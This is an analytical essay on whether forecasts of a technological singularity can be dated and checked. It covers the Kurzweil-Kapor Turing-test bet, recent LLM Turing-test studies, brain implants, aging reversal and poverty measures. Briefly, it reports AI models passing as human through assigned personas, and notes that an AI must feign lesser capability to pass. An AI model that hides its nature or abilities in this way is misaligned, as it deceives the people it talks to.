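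In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and both try to seem human. If judges cannot reliably pick out the person, the machine passes. Turing did not say how expert the judges should be or how long the test should last. Many later researchers have used five minutes, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure comes from a separate prediction. Turing thought that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

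Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Three years later Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet him that none would. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), the stake is $20,000, which will go to the winner's chosen charity. Kapor begins his essay *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) by stressing how much the test demands, since a computer would have to communicate by text at least as competently as a person.

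The two men published their rules as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, sit on a committee with a third member whom they choose together. The committee appoints three judges and three human participants whom the judges do not know. Each judge chats with the computer and with each of the three people for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. Everyone may invent a life story. The computer then has to pass in two ways:

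- At least two of the three judges must say that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1, the least human, to 4, the most human. The computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

The ranking makes the test harder. Suppose the judges rank the computer 2, 3 and 1, and the first two judges call it human. It has fooled enough judges, but its median rank is 2. If the three people have medians of 4, 3 and 1, the computer outranks only one of them and fails.

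These rules replace Turing's "reliably" with votes that anyone can count, but they do not specify how many of a session's three or more trials the computer must pass. If judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would meet the ranking requirement in 56 per cent of trials. In three independent trials, it would meet the requirement at least once 92 per cent of the time, but all three times only 18 per cent of the time. The committee would have to set the number of passes before a session, because it could determine whether a perfect imitator wins or loses.

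The bet also will not show exactly when machines became able to pass. Kurzweil can call for a session before 2029, but he must pay for it or raise the money. If he waits for the final session in 2029, a computer might pass that could have done so years earlier. The bet can settle whether a computer passed by the deadline, but the date of a winning session will depend partly on when someone organised it.

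In 2014 the organisers of a competition announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil had an interest in agreeing, but he found the chatbot lacking and posted a transcript of his own conversation with it. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) asked forecasters on the platform Metaculus who would win the bet, and they gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance.

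### The machines that pass short tests

Much better chatbots have since passed shorter tests. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, asked 284 students and online workers to take turns as judges and human participants. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI model at the same time for five minutes, then chose which one was human. Judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as the human 73 per cent of the time. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would be picked 50 per cent of the time, so judges found GPT-4.5 more convincing than the people.

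It did this well only when Jones and Bergen told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When the prompt gave it only some background information and told it to convince the judge it was human, it won 36 per cent of the time. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23 per cent. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the judges were trying, because judges who guessed at random would have let any machine pass.

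They repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute conversations. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5, which won 59 per cent of its games. For *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a test in Finnish in May 2026. They expected the AI model to do worse because it had probably learned from much less Finnish than English, and because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They also let the model write its own instructions for playing a human, which reduced their influence over its persona. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 took the machine for the human and 3 were undecided.

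| Test | Time | Exchanges with the machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, short | Up to 5 minutes for two chats at once | Typically 8 messages | GPT-4.5 chosen as human in 73% of games |
| Jones and Bergen, longer | 15 minutes for two chats at once | Typically 22 messages | GPT-5 chosen as human in 59% of games |
| Segersven and Henttonen | 30 to 100 minutes | Typically 5 questions | GPT-5.2 chosen as human by 44% of judges, with 8% undecided |
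| The bet | Two hours for each candidate | No limit | Not yet held under the full rules |

The Finnish games lasted longer but contained few questions, partly because each participant was also answering someone else's questions. The result is also less certain than it looks. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which is more likely in a small experiment. By this standard, the model would have passed even if 23 of the 36 judges had been right. They also did not test a weak chatbot like ELIZA for comparison.

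### Would two hours make a difference?

More time could help the judges. Suppose a judge notices one clue every minute, and each clue has a 55 per cent chance of pointing to the right answer. If the judge goes with the majority of the clues, the chance of being right is 59 per cent after five minutes, 65 per cent after fifteen and 86 per cent after two hours. A long test can thus reveal differences that are too small to show up in a short one. A computer also has to keep its invented life consistent for two hours, while the three people only have to remember their real lives, unless they choose to lie.

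But if the clues mislead, more time makes judges worse. In Finland, many judges thought that colloquial language and missing commas were signs of a person, and judgements based on style were wrong much more often than right. If each clue in the example has a 55 per cent chance of pointing to the wrong answer, judges will be wrong 86 per cent of the time after two hours. In practice judges may notice their mistakes, and real clues are not independent, so nobody can work out the result of the bet from a five-minute test.

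One comparison in Jones and Bergen's data suggests that time helps judges a little. Among online workers, the same Llama model with the same persona won 65 per cent of the short games and 56 per cent of the longer ones. The fall could be due to chance, and the model still won more than half of the longer games. Jones and Bergen think that tests of an hour or more might be harder to pass.

The judges in the bet may also be better than those in the short tests, most of whom made small talk or asked about opinions and feelings. The few who typed nonsense or told the other party to ignore its instructions were the most accurate, and a committee could appoint judges who know such methods. However, Jones and Bergen found no consistent sign that people who knew more about AI, or used chatbots more often, were better at spotting them.

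Even a clear win for Kurzweil would not mean that humans and machines no longer differed. Judges in Jones and Bergen's study were often right when they picked the candidate who did not know something as the human. The New Republic reports that Kurzweil, in his 2024 book, observes that an AI now has to make itself seem less capable to pass for a person. An AI that passes this way is hiding a real difference. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a Cambridge University centre for AI research, describes an article in *Science* that criticises the continuing habit of judging AI by how closely it resembles people.

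The result also depends on the judges, who can learn. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which an AI model could use the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear and training. A model might pass with students one year, fail with climbers that year, and fail with the next year's students if they had learned its habits. Even a test of conversation alone could therefore give many dates, and some might later be reversed.

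### A brain connected to the cloud

Kurzweil expects the physical merger to begin in the early 2030s. *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), a profile from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, describes tiny robots that would enter the brain through its smallest blood vessels and connect the cortex, the outer layer that does much of our thinking, to external computers. People could then look things up by thinking, or download a new skill. *„Profetul” singularității*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, reports that he also expects implants like Neuralink's to play a part, but a smaller one than the robots.

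The implants of 2026 do much less, for very few people. Neuralink said in September 2025 that twelve people had its device, and in January 2026 that its trials had 21 participants. The device's 1,024 electrodes pick up signals from a part of the brain that controls movement. Software turns these signals into cursor movements, so that someone with paralysis can type, browse the internet or play games. Neuralink's first recipient controlled a cursor at about 8 bits per second, roughly a fifth of the information rate of ordinary speech. In 2023 researchers at Stanford turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary speech, and about a quarter of the words were wrong.

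All these devices restore an ability that illness or injury has taken away. None of them improves memory or speeds up reasoning. Their signals mostly travel out of the brain, whereas Kurzweil's version would also have to send information in.

The interface in Kurzweil's 2024 book would need at least a few million channels. If a channel roughly equals an electrode, that is at least several thousand times as many as Neuralink's device has. The first BrainGate implant in a person, in 2004, had 96 electrodes, so the number doubled about every six years between then and Neuralink's first operation in 2024. At that pace it would reach four million in the 2090s. Two devices are a poor basis for a trend, and a new design could increase the number much faster, but Kurzweil's schedule requires about twelve doublings in roughly ten years.

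His robots might avoid surgery, but their size is a problem. In 2005 he described machines about as big as blood cells. Such a machine could travel through a capillary, but the gaps between brain cells are more than a hundred times narrower. The neuroscientist David Linden argues that these robots would have no room to move around in the brain. They would have to work from inside the blood vessels, and nobody has shown that they could read or change the activity of individual brain cells from there.

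On a looser reading, the merger of bodies and machines is decades old. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals and send them to the hearing nerve. Few people would say that someone with an implant is indistinguishable from a machine, so the prediction must require more than a device attached to the nervous system. Kurzweil's channel count is a useful start, but he would also have to say how many people must have the device and what it must do for them.

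### Do phones already extend the mind?

Kurzweil often answers doubts about the merger by pointing to phones. According to Nautilus, people no longer memorise directions because the directions are stored in the cloud. Kurzweil compares the connected cortex to a smartphone inside the head, which makes the merger seem like a small step from the phones people already use.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for this view in 1998. They imagined two people going to a museum in New York. Inga remembers the address. Otto has Alzheimer's, so he looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. If Inga had a belief about the address before she recalled it, so did Otto before he opened the notebook, and part of his mind is therefore outside his head.

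They did not count every tool as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he relies on it constantly, can consult it easily, trusts it without checking, and wrote down only what he had already accepted. Someone's list of phone numbers might also meet these conditions. A web search fails the last one because it brings up information the person has never seen, and an AI model's answer fails the third if the user checks it, as they should. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject the argument altogether. They say a tool can be connected to someone's thinking without being part of it, just as a pencil helps with long division but does not do any of the dividing.

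If Clark and Chalmers are right, it doesn't matter whether the phone is in a pocket or inside the skull. An implant might be faster, but the predicted merger already happened when people began to rely on phones. Their example of Otto's notebook would date it thousands of years earlier, to the invention of writing. If Adams and Aizawa are right, even putting the phone inside the skull is not enough. The device would have to take over some of the brain's own work, which could be many decades away.

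Kurzweil has suggested an intermediate criterion, that the non-biological part of our intelligence will become the larger part. Whether this has happened depends on how one measures intelligence. If the measure is calculations per second, hardware worth about $100,000 at 2023 prices matches his estimate for a brain. A programmer who rents more hardware than that for an afternoon would be doing most of her thinking outside her head, even while she was away from the computers. One could instead compare how well people do a task with and without their devices. This would be informative for navigation or mental arithmetic, but a carpenter also does badly without a saw, and nobody thinks the saw is part of his mind. Neither measure captures what Kurzweil seems to mean, and he has not proposed a better one.

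The bet also depends on where one draws this line. Its rules define a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, whether through a brain implant or an external computer. If phones extend the mind, hardly anyone in 2029 could serve as a judge. Kurzweil and Kapor presumably meant to stop people from using computers during the test, and the committee can interpret the rule that way. But testing whether machines can pass for people still requires people who have not merged with machines.

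### Equal standing

Legal equality would be easier to date than a merger because laws take effect on particular days. But legal personhood alone would not be enough. Companies in most countries already have it, in the sense that they can own property and go to court, and nobody considers them indistinguishable from people. Full equality would mean that a machine could also vote, marry and face punishment, and that nobody could own it. Countries would adopt such laws in different years, if they adopted them at all. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI.

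Some human rights are hard to extend to software. Kurzweil expects that by the end of the 2020s people will create digital copies of themselves, which he calls "You 2", from their messages, photographs and videos. Mediafax asks what rights a copy would have and who would answer for its actions. If copies could vote, someone might make a thousand of them before an election. A government would need different rules for beings that can copy themselves, and those rules would distinguish machines from people.

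Moral standing is harder still to establish. Kurzweil admits that no objective test can prove that something is conscious. The New Republic quotes his advice to assume, when in doubt, that an entity is conscious "rather than risk tormenting a sentient being". That risk is a good reason to avoid cruelty, but it does not make the entity our equal. Many people already apply the same caution to animals without giving them the right to vote. Pollsters could measure how many people regard machines as equals, but not whether those people are right.

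### Gradual change and the date

Kurzweil's main defence is that all this will happen gradually. Mediafax reports that he thinks people have already taken the first steps by leaving more of their thoughts and conversations online. Implants and robots would follow in the 2030s, and in the 2040s and 2050s people would rebuild their bodies and brains. In the 2005 book, he also expected most people to become increasingly non-biological as they replaced or improved one part of the brain after another.

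A gradual merger is more plausible than a sudden one, and it answers critics who say that nobody would agree to become a machine overnight. A patient might accept an implant to treat memory loss, and later an upgrade, without ever having to choose between being human and being something else. But if no single step turns a person into a machine, then no date can mark when the change happened.

Researchers can still date gradual changes if they choose a measure. The United Nations estimated that city dwellers first outnumbered country people in 2007. There was no sudden change that year, and countries disagree about what counts as a city, but anyone can understand the claim and check the figures. Kurzweil could similarly predict the year when half of all adults will have a specified kind of brain implant. Even this would fall short of "no distinction", because the other half would still be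 easy to tell from machines. Some people would probably refuse implants for religious or personal reasons, as some now refuse vaccines, and the distinction would last as long as there were such people.

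## What would count as reversing aging?

Kurzweil expects tiny robots to repair the body as well as connect the brain to computers, and he thinks some people alive today could live for centuries. Checking such a forecast requires knowing what would change in a person's body, or in a country's death statistics, if it came true. Specialists in aging have not agreed on what those changes would be.

### The promises and their dates

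In *Escape Velocity*, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004) compared growing old to jumping off a cliff. Gravity pulls the jumper down, but a strong enough jet pack would lift him away from the ground. Medicine would do the same for an aging person if it improved fast enough to raise her remaining life expectancy as she got older. This is usually called longevity escape velocity, meaning that medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year.

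The first therapies could be imperfect. De Grey argued that a 30 per cent increase in healthy lifespan would give the first people to benefit about 20 more years, during which researchers could develop better therapies. In 2004 he thought effective therapies were at least 25 years away and possibly 100, a range from 2029 to 2104. In 2021 he gave even odds of reaching escape velocity by 2036.

Kurzweil predicted in his 2005 book that advances in genetics would reverse aging and let people maintain their bodies indefinitely. According to Nautilus, he says in his 2024 book that people will reach longevity escape velocity by 2030, and that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born. In a 2024 interview with the Guardian, he said people would reach it in the early 2030s, and that a person's probability of dying would then stop rising each year.

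The book's wording is harder to check. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, quotes the heading "Diligent People Will Achieve Longevity Escape Velocity by Around 2030" and finds it closer to proclamation than analysis. If death rates in 2031 are ordinary, Kurzweil could say that most people were not diligent enough. He would need to specify in advance what diligent people do, so that someone could track deaths among a group of them.

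In an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, and that this might double the human lifespan to about 150. He called this "on trend" because life expectancy had nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75.

The past rise in life expectancy is a poor guide to whether aging can be reversed. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* notes that for several decades the increase came mostly from fewer deaths between infancy and middle adulthood. Saving children from diphtheria raises the average without slowing anyone's aging. A second doubling would have to come almost entirely from extending the lives of people who are already old. It would also take a long time to observe, since someone who is 75 in 2036 will not turn 150 until 2111. By 2036 there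 could be new treatments, or death rates so low that statisticians calculate a life expectancy of 150, but nobody would have lived that long.

### Researchers disagree about what aging is

*Disagreement on foundational principles of biological aging* (Gladyshev, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) reports 103 responses to a survey of participants at a 2022 conference on aging. About 30 per cent came from professors, and most of the rest from postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and people in industry. The respondents' definitions of aging fell into ten groups. The most common, with about 30 per cent, was a loss of function over time. Others defined aging as accumulating damage, a rising risk of illness and death, a stage of development, or a program that the body carries out.

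They disagreed just as much about when aging begins. The most popular answer was age 20, chosen by 22 per cent, but nearly half chose a point before birth, such as conception or the formation of egg and sperm cells. If reversing aging means returning the body to its state before aging began, some of these researchers would have to return it to its state at age 20, and others to that of an embryo.

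Definitions of rejuvenation varied even more. Gladyshev and colleagues also asked whether a person is rejuvenated if their biological age, as measured by laboratory tests, falls after they stop smoking. Slightly more people disagreed than agreed, and only 13 were neutral. Those who agree can point to the lower reading, while those who disagree can say that smoking had artificially raised it and quitting only removed the excess.

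The survey may slightly overstate the disagreement. Respondents wrote their own definitions, and "damage" and "loss of function" could be cause and effect in the same process. The survey also covered a single conference, and more than a fifth of respondents were graduate students. But respondents also disagreed on the smoking question, which had fixed answers.

Aging may not be a single process. According to *Open problems in ageing science*, whether fundamental aging processes exist is one of the questions with the largest literature. If they don't, reversing aging could require dozens of separate repairs, each with its own date.

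Forecasts about aging tend to run together four results that researchers can measure separately.

| Result | What to measure | How it could happen without reversing aging |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life | Age at death | Doctors learn to cure a common cancer |
| Longer healthy life | Years lived before serious illness or disability | Better control of blood pressure postpones strokes |
| A lower reading on a biological-age clock | Chemical marks on DNA, or other laboratory tests | A smoker quits |
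| Restored function | Strength, memory, eyesight and so on | A surgeon replaces a cloudy lens in the eye |

After a cataract operation, a woman of 80 may see better than she did at 60, but the rest of her body is as old as before. Gladyshev and colleagues raise the same problem with kidneys. A transplant may improve the whole body, but it replaces the old kidney rather than rejuvenating it.

### How a methylation clock works

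A biological-age clock looks like the quickest way to test for reversed aging, because it needs only a sample of blood or tissue. The best-known clocks use DNA methylation, the attachment of small chemical tags called methyl groups to particular sites on DNA. These tags help control which genes a cell uses. The share of DNA copies that carry a tag rises with age at some sites and falls at others.

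The geneticist Steve Horvath published an influential clock of this kind in 2013, using about 8,000 samples from people whose ages he knew. A statistical procedure selected 353 sites and gave each a weight. To read the clock, a laboratory measures the methylation at each site, multiplies it by the site's weight, adds up the results and converts the total into years. The typical error was 3.6 years.

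Horvath trained this clock to predict years since birth. A perfect prediction would be useless as a measure of health, because a fit person and a frail one born on the same day would get the same reading. The useful information about health is in the clock's errors, but some of those are just noise. In 2022 Albert Higgins-Chen and colleagues found that repeated measurements of the same sample could differ by up to nine years on some widely used clocks. Someone tested once before a treatment and once after could therefore appear several years younger by chance.

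Newer clocks predict illness and death better because their designers trained them on blood tests and death records, but they still rely on correlations. A treatment might change the methylation a clock measures without affecting the causes of frailty, just as dyeing grey hair does not make a person younger.

A reading can even change when no individual cell has changed. Suppose half the cells in a blood sample are of a type that reads 50 and half are of a type that reads 70, so the whole sample reads 60. If a treatment raises the share of the first type to three quarters, the sample's reading falls to 55.

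Clock readings and death rates also don't always change together. Gladyshev and colleagues note that between the ages of 20 and 25, clock readings rise but men's death rates do not. To show that a lower reading means a younger body, researchers would have to lower it in a large group and find that the group had less illness and fewer deaths than a comparison group. That would take years, and the evidence would come from the illnesses and deaths as much as from the clock.

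### The arithmetic of escape velocity

Death statistics offer a more direct test. In adults, the risk of dying within a year rises by roughly 9 per cent with each year of age, so it doubles about every eight years. If a woman of 60 has a 1 per cent risk this year and medicine does not improve, her risk next year will be 1.09 per cent. For it to stay at 1 per cent, the risk for 61-year-olds must fall by about 8.3 per cent (1 − 1/1.09) during the year. The same has to happen at 62, 63 and every later age.

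De Grey gives a similar figure for the rise with age, about 10 per cent in the years when most people die, and treats this as the necessary rate of improvement.

Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, measured how fast mortality fell in 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. The risk of dying between the ages of 55 and 74 fell by an average of 1.8 per cent a year for men and 1.5 per cent for women. In the other age groups they studied, the yearly fall was between 1.4 and 2.3 per cent. Escape velocity would therefore require progress about four to six times as fast.

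The table follows a person whose risk at 60 is 1 per cent, if risks at every age fall at the same steady rate.

| Yearly fall in risk at every age | Risk at 60 | Risk at 80 | Risk at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5.6% | 31% |
| 1.8%, close to the recent rate | 1% | 3.9% | 15% |
| 8.3%, escape velocity | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 12% | 1% | 0.43% | 0.19% |

At the recent rate of improvement, a person's risk of dying doubles about every ten years instead of every eight. That saves many lives, but people still age in the ordinary sense.

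People would still die after reaching escape velocity. If the risk of death stayed at 1 per cent a year, half of all 60-year-olds would die within 69 years, and about one in 13,000 would live to 1,000. A 60-year-old would have an even chance of reaching 1,000 if the yearly risk averaged about 0.07 per cent, close to the risk at age 30 in a rich country.

De Grey claims that if death rates at every age fell by 10 per cent a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. The two could be so close because the 60-year-old's own risk of dying would shrink by about 1.9 per cent a year. Her risks over all future years would then add up to a finite total, about 0.53, and she would have a 59 per cent chance of never dying. But death rates cannot keep falling at that rate, because medicine cannot keep reducing the risk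 from earthquakes and falling trees. As with the hyperbolas, the result depends on extending a formula for ever.

### Which age group, and who could confirm it?

A claim about escape velocity needs to specify whose life expectancy is rising, because life expectancy at birth can rise by more than a year in a year without anyone escaping aging. In an example from *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025), people born in 1902 lived on average 1.08 years longer than people born in 1901. The largest part of that gain came from fewer deaths before the age of five.

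Infants could even meet the definition without any medical progress. Where many babies die in their first year, as was normal in the nineteenth century, a child who survives that year has more years left on average than a newborn. A useful definition should therefore cover the ages at which people die of aging, say from 50 to 90, and require the necessary fall at every one of those ages.

Aging could be reversed in one group decades before another. In the regions that Bonnet and colleagues studied, death rates for men aged 35 to 54 fell by 2.4 per cent a year in the 2010s, while those for women aged 55 to 74 fell by only 0.7 per cent. New therapies might widen such gaps. De Grey expects people who are already frail when the first therapies arrive to gain only 20 or 30 years over their parents, because they would spend many years at high risk while waiting for better ones. People a little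 younger might never become frail.

A single good year would prove little. In the United States, the age-adjusted death rate fell by 9.2 per cent between 2021 and 2022, more than the 8.3 per cent a year needed for escape velocity, but mainly because fewer people died of COVID-19. A stricter test might require the death rate at each age to fall by 8.3 per cent a year for ten years in a row. That would reduce the risk of death at each age by 58 per cent, compared with 17 per cent over ten years at the recent rate. Even this would show only that people had kept up with aging for ten years, because progress could stop afterwards.

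The difficulty comes from how life expectancy is defined. The figure that governments publish each year describes imaginary people who spend their whole lives under that year's death rates. Real people live through many years with different rates, so demographers can't calculate how long people born in a given year actually lived, on average, until nearly all of them have died. Andrade and colleagues could treat only people born up to 1938 as fully observed. If the first person to live to 1,000 was born in 2000, no one can confirm it until 3000.

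### Is life expectancy near a ceiling?

S. Jay Olshansky, a professor of public health at the University of Illinois at Chicago, predicted in 1990 that gains in life expectancy would slow even if medicine improved faster. In *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* he recalls expecting a plateau at around 85 years (88 for women and 82 for men). In 2024 he and his colleagues published a test of this prediction in *Nature Aging*.

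Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* describes a study of death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, together with Hong Kong and the United States. Gains in life expectancy slowed everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong. In Hong Kong, which had the best figures, the researchers expected 12.8 per cent of girls and 4.4 per cent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100. They estimated that death rates would have to fall by about 20 per cent to raise women's life expectancy from 88 to 89. They concluded that radical life extension, which they defined as a gain of about 0.3 years in life expectancy per calendar year, was implausible in this century unless medicine could slow aging itself.

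Bonnet and colleagues found that average annual gains in life expectancy in Western Europe had roughly halved by 2018–19, to 55 days for men and 35 for women. But in the tenth of regions with the highest life expectancy, gains stayed close to two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. They infer that life expectancy has not reached its limit.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the leading regions changed over time. Gains slowed in the regions that led in the 1990s, and others overtook them. Western inner London rose from 132nd place for men in 2005 to first in 2019, and some of that climb may reflect richer and healthier people moving in. Even if the leaders' gains are real, they amount to only two and a half months per year, or about a fifth of a year, and they are measured in life expectancy at birth, not in the years old people have left.

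Andrade and colleagues used six methods to forecast life expectancy in 23 rich countries. In their forecasts, the highest national life expectancy rises by 0.22 to 0.29 years with each year of birth for people born between 1939 and 2000, compared with 0.46 for people born between 1900 and 1938. In Switzerland, 54 per cent of the slowdown came from children under five and only 5 per cent from people over 60. So few young children now die that preventing more of those deaths would add little to life expectancy. The slowdown is therefore a good reason not to extend the twentieth-century trend as Amodei does, but it is very weak evidence about whether researchers can treat aging.

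Olshansky's critics concentrate on this gap. De Grey accepts the data and thinks they show that lifespans will rise by no more than another decade without a breakthrough against aging. But he objects that the paper's title calls such a breakthrough implausible, a claim he says the paper gives no basis for. Olshansky and his colleagues concede that their limits "are not brick walls". The two sides agree about what will happen without new treatments for aging, but nobody can tell from past death rates whether such a treatment will be invented.

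### Reprogramming cells

Many of these researchers hope for a treatment called partial cellular reprogramming. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi showed that four genes could turn an adult mouse cell back into a kind of stem cell. The same method works on human cells, and it resets the methylation age of an old person's skin cell to near zero. But the cell also stops being a skin cell, which would be disastrous in a living body. Partial reprogramming uses some of the same genes for a shorter time, and researchers hope this will restore youthful features while the cell remains the same type.

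*Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* lists reprogramming among the methods that have extended the lives of old animals. In one experiment, the company Rejuvenate Bio gave three of the genes to mice that were 124 weeks old. Treated mice lived about another 18.5 weeks, compared with about 9 for the others. The treatment doubled their remaining life but lengthened their total lifespan by only about 7 per cent.

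De Grey set a much harder test in 2004. Researchers would have to take mice from a long-lived strain, leave them untreated until two thirds of their normal lifespan had passed, and then treble their remaining life. If the strain normally lives three years, treatment would begin at two and the mice would have to live to five. He thought researchers would probably manage this within ten years, given perhaps $100 million a year. They had not done so by 2014, though the kind of research he wanted had received far less money. Unlike most forecasts about aging, his describes a result that researchers could recognise in a laboratory.

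Human trials have a much narrower aim. In January 2026 the American drug regulator allowed Life Biosciences, a company that the geneticist David Sinclair co-founded, to test partial reprogramming in people with glaucoma or another disease of the optic nerve. Doctors inject a virus carrying three of Yamanaka's genes into one eye, and patients take an antibiotic that switches the genes on for a limited time. The trial mainly tests safety, but doctors also check the patients' vision.

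If the patients saw better, the treatment would have restored function in one tissue, which would be very valuable to them. To count as reversing aging, it would also have to work in people whose nerves are merely old, and in organs much harder to reach than the eye. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* doubts that reprogramming could let people live as long as they like, because the body's parts depend on one another so closely that changing how one ages would probably harm others. This is a reason for caution rather than proof, and a trial confined to one eye can't test it.

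### A prize and a bet

In 2023 the XPRIZE Foundation, which the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis started, announced XPRIZE Healthspan, a competition with $101 million in total prizes. To win the main prize, a team must show that a treatment lasting no more than a year restores muscle, brain and immune function in older adults by at least ten years, and ideally by twenty.

In The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025), Sinclair calls the prize "our Wright-brothers moment," but many of the clinicians interviewed doubted that anyone could meet the target. Onlookers in 1903 could see the Wright brothers' aircraft leave the ground, whereas the judges of this prize need a rule for converting test scores into years.

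Suppose the average score on a strength test falls from 100 at age 60 to 90 at age 70. A 70-year-old who improves from 90 to 100 has regained ten years. But if the average on a memory test falls only from 100 to 98, a gain of two points also counts as ten years, and people may gain that much by taking the test twice. Researchers can correct for practice by giving the same tests to a comparison group, but the number of years still depends on how steeply the average falls.

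Improving muscle alone would be too easy a test of reversing aging. In a 1990 study by Maria Fiatarone and colleagues, frail nursing-home residents aged about 90 nearly tripled their leg strength after eight weeks of weight training. Measured in years, that gain might count as decades, yet few people would say the residents were no longer old. The prize is harder to win because it also requires improvements in brain and immune function. It does not require anyone to live longer, so a team could win even if its patients died at the usual age.

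In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that the first person to reach 150 had already been born. According to Discover's *Staying Alive*, the bet began when a journalist attributed an outrageous remark on aging to Austad and Olshansky telephoned his friend about it. The Scientist's *Wanna Bet?* reports that Olshansky considers 130 possible but 150 far out of reach. The two men set up a trust fund with $300, which they expect to grow to $500 million by 2150 through interest and further contributions. Without the contributions, it would have to earn about 10 per cent a year.

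The bet also requires a "functioning, cognizant" person, according to Super Age. Judges could argue about what that means, but age is easy to verify where birth records are good. By contrast, Fox News reports that Horvath has "no doubt" someone will live to 150, but he gives no date, so nothing could prove him wrong.

Austad cannot win the bet soon. The record age is still 122, set by Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997. The oldest living person, Ethel Caterham, turned 117 in August 2026 and would be 150 in August 2059. After about 110, roughly half of the survivors die each year, so without new medicine a 117-year-old has about a one in nine billion chance of living another 33 years. Austad agrees that he needs a breakthrough, probably by the middle of this century, and says Olshansky's 2024 study "changes nothing about our bet".

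The bet has a clear deadline, but its result could be misleading about whether aging has been reversed. One person with very unusual genes and excellent care might reach 150 while everyone else aged as before. Or researchers might learn to reverse aging completely in 2140, when the youngest people who could win for Austad would be about 140. If none of them had survived that long, Olshansky's side would collect the money in 2150 even though aging could be reversed.

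## What would count as ending poverty, hunger and pollution?

Promises to end poverty and hunger should be easier to check than a promise to reverse aging, because the World Bank and the United Nations already estimate how many people are poor or hungry. But they publish several estimates, and these could fall to zero many decades apart. A promise to end pollution is even harder to check, because the word covers thousands of substances.

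### The promises

The publisher of *The Singularity Is Near* advertised it in 2005 as describing a world that had stopped pollution and solved hunger and poverty. Kurzweil expects this mainly because he thinks nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of atoms, will let people make almost any product cheaply. According to Nautilus, his 2024 book predicts that by the late 2020s vertical farms, which grow crops indoors in stacked layers, will make food much cheaper, and 3D printing will end housing shortages. It also predicts that in the 2030s people will print clothes, furniture and hot meals, and that it will be "relatively inexpensive to live at a level that is considered luxurious today".

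Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicts five to ten years of rapid progress after powerful AI arrives, so the period can't be dated until someone decides that powerful AI is here. But he does name a measure. In his "dream scenario", quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, the economies of developing countries grow by 20 per cent a year.

| Promise | When | Measure |
|---|---|---|
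| Kurzweil: much cheaper food | By the late 2020s | The price of food, but he gives no figure |
| Kurzweil: an end to housing shortages | By the late 2020s | None |
| Kurzweil: luxury at low cost | In the 2030s | None |
| Amodei: rapid growth in poor countries | Within five to ten years of powerful AI | Growth in gross domestic product (GDP) of 20 per cent a year |

Amodei's number is the easiest to check, but he presents it as a goal, and it is a growth rate for total output. A country's output could grow that fast while its poorest people gained very little.

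### How the World Bank draws the line

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day, the international poverty line. The amount is in international dollars, an imaginary currency that buys as much in any country as a US dollar buys in the United States. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) bases it on the official poverty lines of 23 low-income countries. The median was Burkina Faso's line, $3.04 a day, which the Bank rounded to $3.00. The previous international poverty line was $2.15.

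With the new line and new data, the Bank's estimate of the number of extremely poor people in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million, though nobody had become poorer. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) shows that the new data made the world's poorest look better off, partly because India had improved its household survey. If the line had only kept up with inflation, it would have risen to $2.38, and about 540 million people would have been below it in 2024, compared with 817 million at $3.00. The line rose faster than inflation mostly because low-income countries had raised their own lines, usually after better surveys showed that households consumed more than earlier surveys had recorded.

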